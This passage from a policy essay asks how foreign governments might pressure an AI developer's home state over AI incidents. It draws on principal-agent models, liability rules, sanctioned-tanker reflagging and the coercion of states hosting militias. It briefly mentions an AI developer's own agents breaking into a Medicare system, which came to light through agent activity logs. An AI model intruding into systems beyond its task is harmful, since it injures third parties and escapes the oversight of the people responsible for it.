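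If the home state decides to act, it must still give the developer a reason to take care. Suppose the necessary precautions cost the developer $0.6 billion a year and the home state penalises 80 per cent of crossings. The fine would have to be at least $0.6 billion ÷ (0.03 × 0.8), or $25 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so taking precautions would reduce its expected losses by just $0.24 billion a year. It would not pay for them, however large the official fine. Sykes and Posner's first condition would therefore fail inside the home state too.

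A regulator that can observe the precautions has a much easier task because it doesn't need to wait for a crossing. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance each year of catching a developer that skips the precautions, a fine of $0.75 billion is enough to make skipping them unprofitable. This is more than 30 times smaller than the fine needed if the regulator can act only after a crossing, because a developer that skipped the precautions would expect to pay it in most years.

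The calculation changes again when a country has several developers. If five well-supervised developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a crossing in a year, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. That is higher than the 4 per cent risk from a single unsupervised developer. But a regulator can use the same staff and methods for all five. If the $5 billion programme covered them all and cut each one's risk from 4 to 1 per cent, the expected saving would be $7.5 billion a year, so the original $100 billion threat would be enough to justify the programme.

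### Why punishment recurs even when the agent tries

The example so far assumes that foreign governments punish half of crossings. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared ask when a punisher would carry out its threats. In their model, a government relies on a local leader to keep order, as Rome relied on client kings and tribes along its borders. The government is the principal and closely resembles the threatening state, while the local leader is the agent and closely resembles the home state.

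The two sides deal with each other repeatedly. In each period, the principal first decides whether to intervene. If it doesn't, the agent decides whether to make an effort to prevent disturbances, such as riots or raids. Effort is a burden to the agent. The principal cannot see whether the agent made an effort, only how large the resulting disturbance is. Large disturbances are more likely when the agent makes no effort, but bad luck can cause them even when it does.

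If the principal intervenes, it controls disturbances itself and decides how much force to use. Using more than the minimum force hurts the agent and places a greater burden on the principal without reducing disturbances at the time. The only purpose of the extra force is to make the agent want to avoid another intervention.

Both sides would be better off if the agent made an effort and the principal stayed away. If they met only once, though, the agent would make no effort and the principal, expecting this, would intervene. Repeated dealings make cooperation possible because the principal can stay away as long as disturbances remain small. The agent then makes an effort if

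β × q × L ≥ c,

where c is the cost of effort, q is the amount by which effort raises the chance of avoiding punishment, L is what the agent loses if punishment begins, and β is a number below 1 that reflects how much it cares about the next period.

If the principal forgave every disturbance that could have been bad luck, effort would not affect the chance of punishment, so q would be zero and the agent would stop trying. The principal must therefore punish some large disturbances even though the agent has been making an effort all along. It can overlook disturbances below a threshold, because very large ones are stronger evidence of neglect.

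A home state that supervised its developers well could also be punished. In the invented example, a country with five well-supervised developers would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one penalty over ten years. A threatening state could punish well-supervised countries less often by penalising only crossings that good oversight would almost always prevent, such as an intrusion that continued for months. A brief break-in like the one at Medicare would be weaker evidence of neglect.

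### Why severe punishment must be short

Punishing also harms the principal, and Padró i Miquel and Yared assume that the principal cannot bind itself in advance. It can always abandon harsh measures and permanently switch to intervening with minimal force. It will therefore use harsh measures only if it expects to benefit from the agent's renewed effort soon enough. If the punishment is more severe, cooperation must resume sooner.

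Suppose that restored cooperation would be worth $60 billion in total to a threatening state. Sanctions that cost its own economy $10 billion a month would be credible for at most six months, and sanctions that cost $3 billion a month for at most 20. The home state's officials can do the same calculation, so they may not believe a threat to cut off all trade for years.

In the model, making a punishment harsher beyond a certain level reduces the total harm to the agent. Each increase in force adds less pain than the one before and also shortens the punishment, so the shorter duration eventually outweighs the extra pain. The principal does best at the level where more force and more time would burden it equally for each unit of harm to the agent.

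A principal that could commit itself would make punishment permanent once it began. This stronger threat would keep the agent working while letting the principal forgive more disturbances, so both sides would benefit at the start. A legislature might partly commit itself by writing into law sanctions that ministers could not easily lift. But once the punishment had begun, the principal would be worse off than under minimal intervention and would want to break its promise.

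Padró i Miquel and Yared also work out how punishments change with circumstances. If effort becomes more burdensome for the agent, punishments become harsher, shorter and more frequent. This could happen with AI if more capable systems made restraint more burdensome for home states. If punishing becomes less burdensome for the principal, or disturbances harm it more, punishments become harsher but less frequent.

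Rewards can sometimes replace punishment. If both sides care enough about the future, the principal can pay the agent after quiet periods and may never have to intervene. A group of threatening states could offer a home state easier access to chips or markets on similar terms. If the agent could pay unlimited compensation after each large disturbance, the principal would always prefer that to intervening, because it would receive money instead of spending it.

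The model does not fit sanctions perfectly, because the principal's intervention in the model also suppresses the disturbances, while tariffs on American exports would not stop an American company's AI agents from breaking into computer systems. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be a closer match. However, Padró i Miquel and Yared say that their main results still hold if direct control is worse for the principal than tolerating an agent that makes no effort.

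### When interests diverge too far

A principal can make up for some difference in interests with larger rewards or stronger threats. *Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake 2019) applies a related theory to nine cases in which a powerful state worked through a local ally or proxy, from Nazi-occupied Denmark to Afghanistan. Proxies typically complied when the rewards and punishments suited their domestic politics. When the two sides' interests diverged too far, the powerful state had to act directly or accept that indirect control would not work.

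Suppose, in the invented example, that the home state's leaders believed restraining developers would also give a rival a military advantage, and valued that loss at $20 billion a year. Oversight would then cost $25 billion a year in all, and the penalty would have to exceed about $1.7 trillion. Few threatening states could impose a penalty that large, and one that tried would probably suffer heavily itself.

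Berman and Lake also studied proxies that were weaker than the states directing them. Leading AI developers are based in countries that include the United States and China, so most threatening states would be trying to control a stronger country. They would have less to offer it and less to threaten it with, so they would reach the limits of indirect control sooner.

A state could act directly by pressuring the developer, as Australia did with OpenAI, or by blocking its products. A state with the means could also use sabotage.

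### Strict responsibility or due diligence?

A threatening state must also decide whether to punish the home state for every crossing or only for those that reasonable oversight could have prevented. The first rule is strict responsibility, which space law applies to damage that space objects cause on the ground. The second is due diligence, the usual standard for harm caused by private actors.

Sykes and Posner explain the usual standard by pointing out that states have limited control over private citizens. A government cannot prevent every assault on a foreigner at a reasonable cost, but it can provide courts and police. In 1925 a tribunal held Mexico responsible after a former mine employee murdered his American superintendent in front of many witnesses. The police had taken more than an hour to assemble a mounted search party, which failed to catch the murderer even though he was on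 foot, and they did little when he went on living nearby. A penalty for such neglect gives local authorities a reason to act, without making them pay for murders they could not have stopped.

In the invented example, due diligence gives the home state a stronger incentive to oversee companies than strict responsibility does, as long as foreign governments can judge its effort correctly. A diligent government still pays for some accidents under strict responsibility but for none under due diligence, so oversight saves it $2 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion.

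| Rule, with a $100 billion penalty | Expected yearly cost without oversight | Expected yearly cost with oversight | Saving from oversight | Penalty needed to justify $5 billion of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $333 billion |
| Due diligence, always judged correctly | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $250 billion |
| Due diligence, judged wrongly 30 per cent of the time | $1.4 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.25 billion | $400 billion |

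Due diligence loses its advantage if foreign governments often misjudge whether a state was diligent. With these figures, strict responsibility gives the stronger incentive once they are wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. They may well be wrong that often, because most of the evidence about a home state's oversight is in its own files and those of its developers. Inspections or independent audits would make due diligence a better deterrent.

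Strict responsibility has another advantage when nobody knows which precautions work. A government judged on its effort has reason to take the precautions that foreign officials will ask about. If it is punished for every crossing, it also has reason to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Without a treaty, a threatening state could hold a company's home state strictly responsible only through unfriendly but lawful steps, because countermeasures require a breach by that state.

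Both rules can discourage the monitoring they are meant to encourage. Sykes and Posner note that monitoring can create records that victims can use in court, so an employer that could supervise its staff well may choose not to. They cite a 1994 article by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on the potentially perverse effects of corporate criminal liability. Suppose that a home state's monitoring cut the yearly risk of a crossing only from 4 to 3 per cent, but produced records that raised the share of crossings punished from 50 to 80 per cent. Under strict responsibility, the state's expected penalty would rise from $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, so it would be better off not monitoring.

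One reply is to make monitoring part of the duty. Sykes and Posner suggest that for some kinds of misconduct, such as sexual harassment at work, it may be best to hold an employer liable only if it fails to set and enforce a policy against the misconduct. Under such a rule, a diligent government could use good records to defend itself, while missing records would count against it.

Another option is to reduce the penalty for crossings that the home state reports. If the state paid $50 billion for a reported crossing but had an 80 per cent chance of paying the full $100 billion for a concealed one, it would gain by reporting. Its expected cost would fall to $1.5 billion a year, so it would be better off monitoring than remaining ignorant.

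Developers face the same temptation to avoid keeping evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing records of its own agents' activity, and a company without such records might have had nothing to report. A home state could therefore require developers to keep these records, punish them for gaps, and treat those that report incidents promptly more leniently than those that conceal them.

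## What have flag states done when pressed over private ships?

Governments have more experience pressing one another over private ships than over AI developers. On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, the state that registered it. If a privately owned tanker breaks the rules, other governments usually have to raise the matter with that state, which may know almost nothing about the owner. Since 2022, Western governments have pressed flag states around the world over tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Large ships keep one identification number for life, so researchers can track where they went after a flag state gave in to pressure.

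### How a ship gets its flag

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between ship and state. Article 94 requires the state to effectively control its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters", such as safety and working conditions. According to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, the link is meant to make that control more effective. But the Convention doesn't define the link, and no binding treaty governs registration. A 1986 convention on registration never took effect because too few states ratified it.

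Many states run open registries, which accept owners with no real tie to the country. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from a British defence think tank, traces the practice to the 1920s, when American owners registered ships in Panama so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. The registries of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now account for over 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity.

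An open registry can still supervise its ships. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), a law journal article, says that doubts about whether such registries could control foreign-owned ships had largely subsided. More recent problems have come mainly from smaller registries that check very little.

Some states hire companies to run their ship registries. Intershipping Services, in the United Arab Emirates, has run Gabon's, and a company in Cyprus runs Sierra Leone's. Mitchell Polman, who wrote about the oil tankers for the American think tank CEPA in September 2026, said Equatorial Guinea used a Turkish company and knew little about what went on under its flag. The state remains legally responsible for the ships, but it depends on a contractor that earns money by registering them. Foreign pressure then has to pass through both the government and the contractor before it reaches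 the shipowner.

Port states, the countries whose harbours a ship visits, provide a second check because they can inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. Under agreements known as the Paris and Tokyo memoranda, groups of port states use inspection records to rank flags on white, grey and black lists. Ships from badly ranked flags face more inspections and sometimes bans. Foreign governments thus have evidence about a flag state's supervision that doesn't come from the flag state. Australia had no comparable independent evidence about OpenAI. But port inspectors cannot examine ships that stay away from their harbours, or stop another country from registering a ship that has lost its flag.

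### The 2015 opinion on illegal fishing

In 2013 a fisheries commission of seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what obligations a flag state has when its ships fish illegally in another country's waters. Stephens (2015) explains in *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* that most of the region's fisheries were already fully exploited or overexploited. Foreign ships were taking fish that the coastal states struggled to protect alone.

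The Tribunal answered in April 2015 that a flag state is liable only if it fails to exercise due diligence, the same standard that applies to states that sponsor seabed mining. It must monitor its ships, and its penalties must be heavy enough to deter violations and remove the profit from them. If a coastal state reports a suspected violation, the flag state must investigate and tell the coastal state what action it took.

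The Tribunal added that the frequency of illegal fishing does not settle whether the flag state broke its duty. Even after dozens of offences, a coastal state would still have to show what the flag state had failed to do. A state harmed repeatedly by AI agents would have the same difficulty. But the duty to investigate and reply would be useful in an AI agreement, because it would oblige the home state to look into an incident it might otherwise prefer not to know about.

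### Pressure over sanctioned oil

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries tried to limit its oil income with a price cap, which barred their insurers, banks and shipping companies from serving any cargo of Russian oil sold above a set price. Russia responded by building up a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that had hidden owners and did not use Western services. The United States, the European Union and Britain sanctioned hundreds of these ships by name and asked flag states to remove them from their registries.

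Many flag states complied. RUSI reports that Panama removed more than 650 ships from its register between 2019 and 2025 after diplomatic approaches, and announced it would stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by CREA, a research group that tracks Russian energy exports, finds that Panama cut the number of sanctioned shadow tankers on its register by almost two-thirds from May 2025. Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs.

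Gabon was less cooperative at first. When Liberia removed tankers owned by Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, from its registry, Gabon's quickly registered them. In July 2025 Britain and the EU sanctioned Intershipping, the company that ran Gabon's registry, without waiting for Gabon's government to put pressure on it. The Swedish Coast Guard's *Russia-bound maritime traffic across the Baltic Sea* later listed Gabon among the states that had excluded oil tankers.

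Intershipping also ran the registry of Comoros. The number of shadow tankers under the Comoran flag peaked in June 2025, the month before the sanctions, and collapsed within months. The number under the Gambian flag peaked in October and then also collapsed. *Can Cameroon reclaim its maritime flag after shadow fleet abuse?*, from the South African research institute ISS Africa, attributes the tankers' departure from the Gambian flag to Western diplomatic pressure.

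Many of the displaced ships went to Cameroon, which then came under EU pressure too. Its government suspended new registrations for ships operating outside its waters, ordered an audit of the register and drafted a decree requiring officials to verify ships' real owners. By September 2026 it had removed 55 sanctioned tankers, according to CEPA, but another 150 were still listed under its flag. Cameroon said at least 20 of those were using the flag fraudulently.

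ISS Africa's account suggests that Cameroon lacked the means to control these ships. Its four registration offices were not connected to one another. Officials could not look up a ship's previous flags, check whether its owner was under sanctions, or track the ship day by day. Forgers in Turkey, Georgia and Montenegro had copied the signatures of all four office heads and were issuing fake certificates. Foreign pressure gave Cameroon a reason to act, but it did not supply the staff or computer systems Cameroon needed.

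These governments had little reason to defend the tankers. Polman points out that Cameroon and Sierra Leone have trade agreements with both the EU and Britain, and need those markets more than they need Russia. Cameroon charges about $435 in fees for a ship of up to 10,000 gross tons. Even if large tankers paid ten times as much, 150 of them would bring in only about $650,000.

### Where the ships went

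Losing a flag seldom stopped a tanker from operating. According to CREA figures up to September 2025, reported by Shipping Telegraph, 134 ships changed flag within three months of coming under sanctions, and 85 changed at least twice within six months. Owners can often get a new flag in days.

Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* examines the past and present flags of 797 sanctioned ships, using data from February 2026. It divides each ship's history evenly among its flags, so that ships with many flags don't count for more. By this measure, the Marshall Islands lost about 70 ships and gained 4, while Cameroon gained 52 and lost 3, Sierra Leone gained 62 and lost 5, and Russia gained 80 and lost 4. The data give no dates for past flags, and some of the ships must have left their old registers years earlier in ordinary sales. The study therefore shows which way the fleet moved, but not how much of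 the movement resulted from pressure.

More recent counts show ships moving from one small registry to the next. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), a monthly review from the Kyiv School of Economics, found that 41 tankers had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025. Twenty of them had switched from the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and twelve had already left for another flag, mostly Russia's. During this time, Equatorial Guinea was reforming its registry and had cut ties with the Turkish contractor.

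Other owners falsely claimed a flag for their ships. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) identified 113 ships that used false flags while carrying €4.7 billion worth of Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025. A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, and Article 110 of the Convention allows a warship to board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. European navies and coastguards began boarding such ships. The number of shadow tankers with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, which CREA attributes to ships being detained.

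One tanker's record shows how little a detention could achieve. Estonia stopped the *Kiwala* in April 2025 because Djibouti, whose flag it was flying, had no record of it, and released it two weeks later, after its owners had sorted out the papers. That autumn France detained and later released the *Boracay*, which was sailing under Benin's flag with 750,000 barrels of Russian crude. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Shadow Fleet Continues to Sail* used identification numbers to establish that the two were the same ship. By July 2026 it was called the *Phoenix* and had a Russian flag.

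### The move to the Russian flag

Foreign flags had let Russia deny its connection to these tankers and avoid responsibility for their condition. As foreign registries closed and boardings increased, Russia began to register the tankers itself. *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia* (Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock, 2026) counted 148 Russian-flagged ships in the active shadow fleet at the end of May 2026.

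A Russian flag makes enforcement harder in two ways. It removes the legal ground for most boardings, because the ship is no longer stateless. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, attributes every successful European boarding up to July 2026 to a missing or false flag. The Russian flag also turns a police matter into a possible military confrontation. Russian warships have escorted some tankers through the English Channel, and Russia once detained a Greek-owned tanker leaving an Estonian port in apparent retaliation for European enforcement.

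The risk may be smaller than European governments fear. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard was chasing the tanker *Bella 1*, which had escaped near Venezuela under a fake Guyanese registration. During the chase the ship switched to a Russian flag and the name *Marinera*, and its crew painted the Russian colours on the hull. A Russian naval vessel set out to meet it, according to Insurance Journal, but American forces boarded it south of Iceland first. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock note that Russia did not respond in any meaningful way. But the United States is better placed than Estonia or Denmark to risk a Russian response.

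Registering the ships also has drawbacks for Russia. Its tankers cannot enter EU ports, and refiners and banks can no longer claim they didn't know whose oil they were handling. Russia also takes on the duties of a flag state. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock argue that the lenient standard of the 2015 opinion would not help Russia much, since it knowingly runs a register for a fleet built to evade sanctions and declines to supervise the ships. In March 2026 a Russian-flagged gas carrier, the *Arctic Metagaz*, exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for over a month. Russia sent no salvage ships, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the wreck.

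Making Russia pay for such failures is harder. After it seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in 2013, a tribunal awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million. Russia never accepted the tribunal's authority, but in 2019 it agreed to pay €2.7 million to settle the case. The Netherlands had a clear legal claim against a powerful state, and it recovered only half the award, six years after the seizure.

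For a time Russia registered only some of the ships. New Russian registrations in CREA's count peaked at 25 in December 2025 and fell to 3 in June 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, written in the spring, suggested that Russia did not want to be blamed for a major oil spill and still hoped to look like a respectable maritime power. RUSI thought it unlikely that Russia would register most of the fleet.

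That forecast was soon out of date. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), which reproduces figures from the shipping journal Lloyd's List, reports that 86 ships moved to the Russian flag between the start of July and early October. By October, according to KSE Institute's figures, Russian-flagged ships carried 44 per cent of shadow-fleet shipments.

In December President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that simplified ship registration, including for foreign owners. It covers only ships less than 25 years old and above 6,000 gross tons, according to MarineLink's *Russia Eases Ship Registration Rules to Bolster Tanker Fleet Expansion* (2026). Richard Meade, the editor of Lloyd's List, had called an earlier draft "a quality filter, not a free-for-all" in the publication's *The Daily View*. The filter is loose, since the age limit is ten years higher than Panama's.

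### Why expelling ships was the easy answer

When pressed, flag states often acted, mostly by removing ships from their registers. A government can remove a tanker with a letter. To control it, the government would have to inspect the hull, trace the owner, follow the voyages and penalize people who live abroad. Removal also ends the flag state's responsibility for anything the ship does afterwards. A small state threatened with the loss of European trade therefore has good reason to prefer removal, even if the ship then does the same thing under another flag.

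The threats were believable, and most of the states used the power they had. But the fifth of the six links between a threat and a crossing failed, because the owners moved their ships to other flags instead of changing their conduct. Shadow tankers carried 3.6 million barrels a day in October 2026, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, although Russia's total seaborne oil exports had fallen by 6 per cent.

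Despite these totals, the pressure may have had some effect. An oil crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and American waivers had made Russian oil easier to sell in 2026, and the fleet might have grown more without the removals. RUSI also argues that repeated flag changes, intermediaries and the risk of detention made the fleet more expensive to run. But the governments applying pressure wanted to reduce the amount of oil moving through the shadow fleet, and by late 2026 it had increased.

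The shipowners were also unusually hard to influence. An owner whose tanker exists to carry sanctioned oil cannot comply with sanctions without giving up that business. An AI developer asked to monitor its internal agents or abandon one kind of experiment could comply and keep selling all its current products, so it would have less reason to relocate. If a red line forbade the developer's most profitable work, the developer would be in a position closer to the tanker owner's.

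### Could an AI developer change its home state?

A developer could formally move abroad almost as easily as a tanker can change flags, by setting up a foreign parent company. That alone would achieve little, because its old home state would keep authority over the offices, employees and data centres that remained there, and could still punish the company through them. To escape that authority, the developer would have to move the things it needs to build models.

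**Data centres** are the hardest to move. A tanker keeps its equipment when it changes flag, while a large data centre is fixed to its site and depends on a power supply that may take years to arrange. But a developer can rent computing power in another country without moving any staff, so a company might avoid a domestic ban on one type of training by running only that project on foreign servers. Its government could extend the ban to its companies' work abroad, but that work would be harder to detect.

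Control over chips gives some governments additional leverage over AI developers. Nobody has comparable control over the supply of second-hand tankers. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts their export to several countries, including China. A developer that left the United States against the government's wishes might be unable to buy the next generation of chips in its new home. This leverage is weaker if the new home already has large data centres, because their existing chips would keep working.

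Staff can leave more quickly. A few hundred researchers may hold much of a developer's expertise, and a democratic government ordinarily cannot forbid them to emigrate. They would still need visas and reasons to uproot their families, and some might refuse to work for a company that had moved to escape safety rules.

**Model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, are the easiest to move. Even a very large model fits on a few portable drives. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run or alter the model in any country. A government can order the developer to delete its own copy, but it cannot recall the others or strike them from a register as it can a ship. Threats against the home state can therefore influence whether a company publishes a dangerous model, but do little about the model afterwards. People who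 obtain published weights still lack the data, staff and computing power needed to train the next model, so a red line against certain kinds of training would depend less on controlling copies.

Governments have tried to control some of these movements. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The next administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply. This suggests that the US government can claim such a power when it wants to, but that a new administration can remove it within months.

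China has asserted authority over an AI company that had already moved its headquarters abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, was founded in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December the American company Meta announced plans to buy it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. The review began only after Manus had moved and found a buyer, so it is better evidence that a government will contest a foreign sale than that it can stop a company from leaving. Manus was also small and built its product on other companies' models, and a frontier developer with its own large data centres would find it harder to leave quietly.

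Pressure can still be worthwhile even if some developers would leave. In the earlier invented example, government oversight cuts a developer's yearly risk of a crossing from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If the developer might instead move to a laxer country, where the risk would be 6 per cent, oversight would still reduce the overall risk as long as the chance of a move was below 60 per cent. But the original home state would escape punishment whether the developer became safer or left, so a threatening state that cared about reducing the risk would have to check where the developer had gone.

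A large home state would be much less willing than Cameroon to solve its problem by expulsion. Cameroon lost a few hundred dollars in fees for a small ship, while the United States would lose far more if it drove out a frontier developer. It would therefore have more reason to keep the company and supervise it, but also more to gain by protecting it from foreign pressure.

The tankers moved from states that were easy to press to one that was hard to press. Most frontier developers already have that protection because they are in the United States or China. A smaller country that hosts a developer might give in to a threat as quickly as Panama did. If the developer then moved to the United States or China, the next threat would have to target a government much better able to ignore it.

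## What have states done when threatened over armed groups and criminals on their soil?

Suppressing a militia is harder for a government than removing a tanker from its register, which takes only a letter. The militia may fight back, and people near the border may trust it more than they trust the government. States have still spent decades trying to make other states suppress such groups. Israel has threatened and bombed its neighbours over guerrillas who attacked from their territory. The United States has pressed Pakistan over the Taliban and Russia over criminal hackers. The state a group operates from is called the host state, and its position resembles that of a developer's home state after a crossing.

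The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili use the term "triadic coercion" for military threats or strikes against a host state that are meant to make it act against a group on its soil. Their 2018 book, *Triadic Coercion*, examines seventy years of Israel's use of the strategy. The project grew out of the 2006 war in Lebanon, which led them to wonder why Israel would bombard a weak state to make it stop a strong militia.

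### Israel and its neighbours

Pearlman and Atzili studied every state on Israel's borders since 1949 (Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon), along with the Palestinian Authority from the 1990s, rather than picking out the most striking episodes. Israel was the coercing state in every case and usually had the stronger army, so military superiority alone cannot explain why some threats worked and others failed.

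Pearlman and Atzili's main finding is that triadic coercion can succeed only against a host with at least a minimum of strength, because the host must be able to do what the coercing state demands. In other forms of coercion, a state would normally prefer a weak opponent. They told the online magazine Jadaliyya that the strength a host needs has two parts, cohesion and capacity. Cohesion means that decision-making is unified enough for leaders to recognise that avoiding foreign attacks is in the national interest, and to act on it. Capacity means that the government can design measures against the group and has the authority at home to carry them out even if they are unpopular. Neither requires the ability to defeat Israel.

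Egypt provides examples of both failure and success in restraining armed groups. In the early 1950s, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and some attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. According to Pearlman and Atzili, King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew him in 1952 both wanted to prevent the raids, but they lacked the policing power and the authority over people in the Gaza Strip to do so.

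This changed after the Suez War of 1956, in which Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt and then withdrew under international pressure. The war strengthened President Gamal Abdel Nasser politically, and his reforms at home strengthened his government further. But he had also learned that Egypt could not beat Israel, so he had more reason to avoid being dragged into another fight. Egypt tightened its control of the border, particularly around Gaza, and the attacks from its territory stopped.

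The case shows how a strong host can pass pressure on, but it does not isolate the effect of strength, because Nasser's fear of Israel and his control over Egypt increased at the same time. UN peacekeepers also arrived on the border after the war and stayed until 1967.

Syria's main problem was a lack of cohesion. After the Baath Party seized power in 1963, its rival factions competed to give Palestinian groups support and freedom to operate (Pearlman 2019). Israel carried out intense strikes and demanded that Syria "take responsibility" for the border, but the same rivalry kept the government from restraining the groups. Atzili writes in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah* that Israeli threats worked as intended in the 1970s, under the stable regime of Hafez al-Assad.

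Lebanon lacked both parts of strength when Hezbollah, a Shia militia and political party backed by Iran, captured two Israeli soldiers in July 2006. Israel's military chief, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting off Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages until its government took responsibility. When a minister asked whether that government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this was not his business.

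The war did not make the Lebanese government disarm Hezbollah. It killed 165 Israelis, whereas Hezbollah's attacks had killed an average of four Israelis a year over the previous six years. At that rate, Hezbollah would have taken about 40 years to kill as many. Pearlman and Atzili offer this comparison only as a starting point, because nobody knows how many would have died without the war. The case is also an imperfect test of triadic coercion because American pressure kept Israel from making the Lebanese state its official target, although Atzili says the army did much the same thing under other guises.

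Pearlman and Atzili attribute such decisions to strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that make leaders see a response as right whether or not it works. Atzili writes that Israeli leaders held Lebanon responsible because they thought it should stop Hezbollah. A state angry about an AI accident might punish the developer's home state for the same reason, without asking whether that government could have prevented the accident.

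### Lebanon after 2024

By 2025 Lebanon had a government that wanted to disarm Hezbollah. After a ceasefire in November 2024, the army moved into the south and removed thousands of rockets and missiles. It announced in January 2026 that it controlled the area south of the Litani River. On 2 March the government banned Hezbollah's military activities, which RUSI's *Hollowing Out Lebanon* calls the most assertive declaration of its kind by any Lebanese government.

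Enforcing the ban across the country was much harder. The army recruits from all of Lebanon's religious communities, and RUSI warns that ordering it to fight Hezbollah could split it along sectarian lines. Courts gave only symbolic fines to Hezbollah members caught moving weapons. Just Security's *Washington Is Backing the Wrong Lebanon Strategy* describes the army as underfunded and dependent on foreign support. It argues that the government did what it could "by decree" while Israeli attacks weakened the institutions needed to do the rest. The attacks also helped Hezbollah argue that only its weapons could protect the population. In August 2026 the army was still entering "pilot zones" around a few southern villages, according to *The Day After Disarmament* (2026).

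Punishment can therefore make a willing government less able to comply. Trade sanctions could discredit the officials who favoured AI regulation, especially if voters came to see regulation as surrender to foreigners, even though sanctions would not physically damage the regulator as bombing would.

### Is weakness an excuse?

Keren Fraiman, then a doctoral student at MIT, put more emphasis on willingness in *Not in your backyard* (2010). Fraiman accepted that some hosts are too weak to act, but argued that inaction often reflects their priorities. Jordan had limited resources, yet it increased border patrols against Palestinian fighters in the 1950s and expelled them in the 1970s. In Fraiman's account, the Egyptian government first supported the raids and then largely withdrew its support. Pearlman and Atzili's claim that Egypt was unable to stop the raids concerns the early 1950s, so both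 accounts could be right about different years.

Fraiman sets out three things that determine what action would cost a host:

- whether the group serves the host's foreign policy
- whether it threatens or helps the regime
- how much support it has among the population

In a 2014 doctoral thesis, Fraiman found strong support for a related theory in three cases, one involving Israel and Jordan and two involving Turkey's conflict with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

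As with the tankers, part of the problem simply moved. Many of the fighters Jordan expelled went to Lebanon, where the state was weaker.

Pearlman and Atzili look beyond Israel in a single chapter on India and Turkey, and caution that the Indian case needs fuller study. According to a review in South Asian Voices, they judge that India failed to coerce Pakistan in 2001 and 2008 because the Pakistani regime was weak. Pakistan banned militant groups, but parts of the state, including its intelligence agencies, continued to help them.

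The reviewer offers two more successes as support for the theory. In December 2003 Bhutan expelled Indian separatists in its first military operation in 140 years. But India had relied on diplomatic pressure and assistance, so the case hardly fits Pearlman and Atzili's definition of triadic coercion. The reviewer also doubts that Bhutan could have removed the separatists earlier, and says it had become strong enough by the time it acted. If a regime's success is the main evidence of its strength, the theory cannot be proved wrong. In the other case, from the 1980s, Pakistan's intelligence service stopped supporting Sikh separatists under an agreement reached after covert Indian attacks. Pakistan, the threatened state, was running the operation itself, so it did not have to control an independent group.

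Turkey's 1998 threat against Syria is a better test. That October, Turkey threatened war over the PKK, and Syria soon expelled the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and agreed to stop supporting the group. Assad's regime was strong, as the theory requires, but it had also been strong during the many years it sheltered Öcalan, so its strength cannot explain why it changed course in 1998. It changed course because the threat of war made sheltering him too dangerous.

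### Pakistan, 2001 to 2011

American pressure on Pakistan shows how a host state can comply with demands about one armed group but not another. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States made seven demands of Pakistan, including help against al-Qaeda and an end to Pakistani support for the Taliban government in Afghanistan. President Pervez Musharraf later said that Richard Armitage, an American official, had threatened to bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age", though Armitage denied using those words. Musharraf accepted the demands. Over the next decade the United States also paid Pakistan roughly $20 billion in aid and reimbursements for military costs.

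Pakistan did a great deal against al-Qaeda. Its security services helped capture several senior members, including, in 2003, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks. In 2009 the army drove the Pakistani Taliban, which was attacking the state, out of the Swat valley. Fraiman cites this offensive as evidence that Pakistan had capabilities it could use once fighting the group became a national priority.

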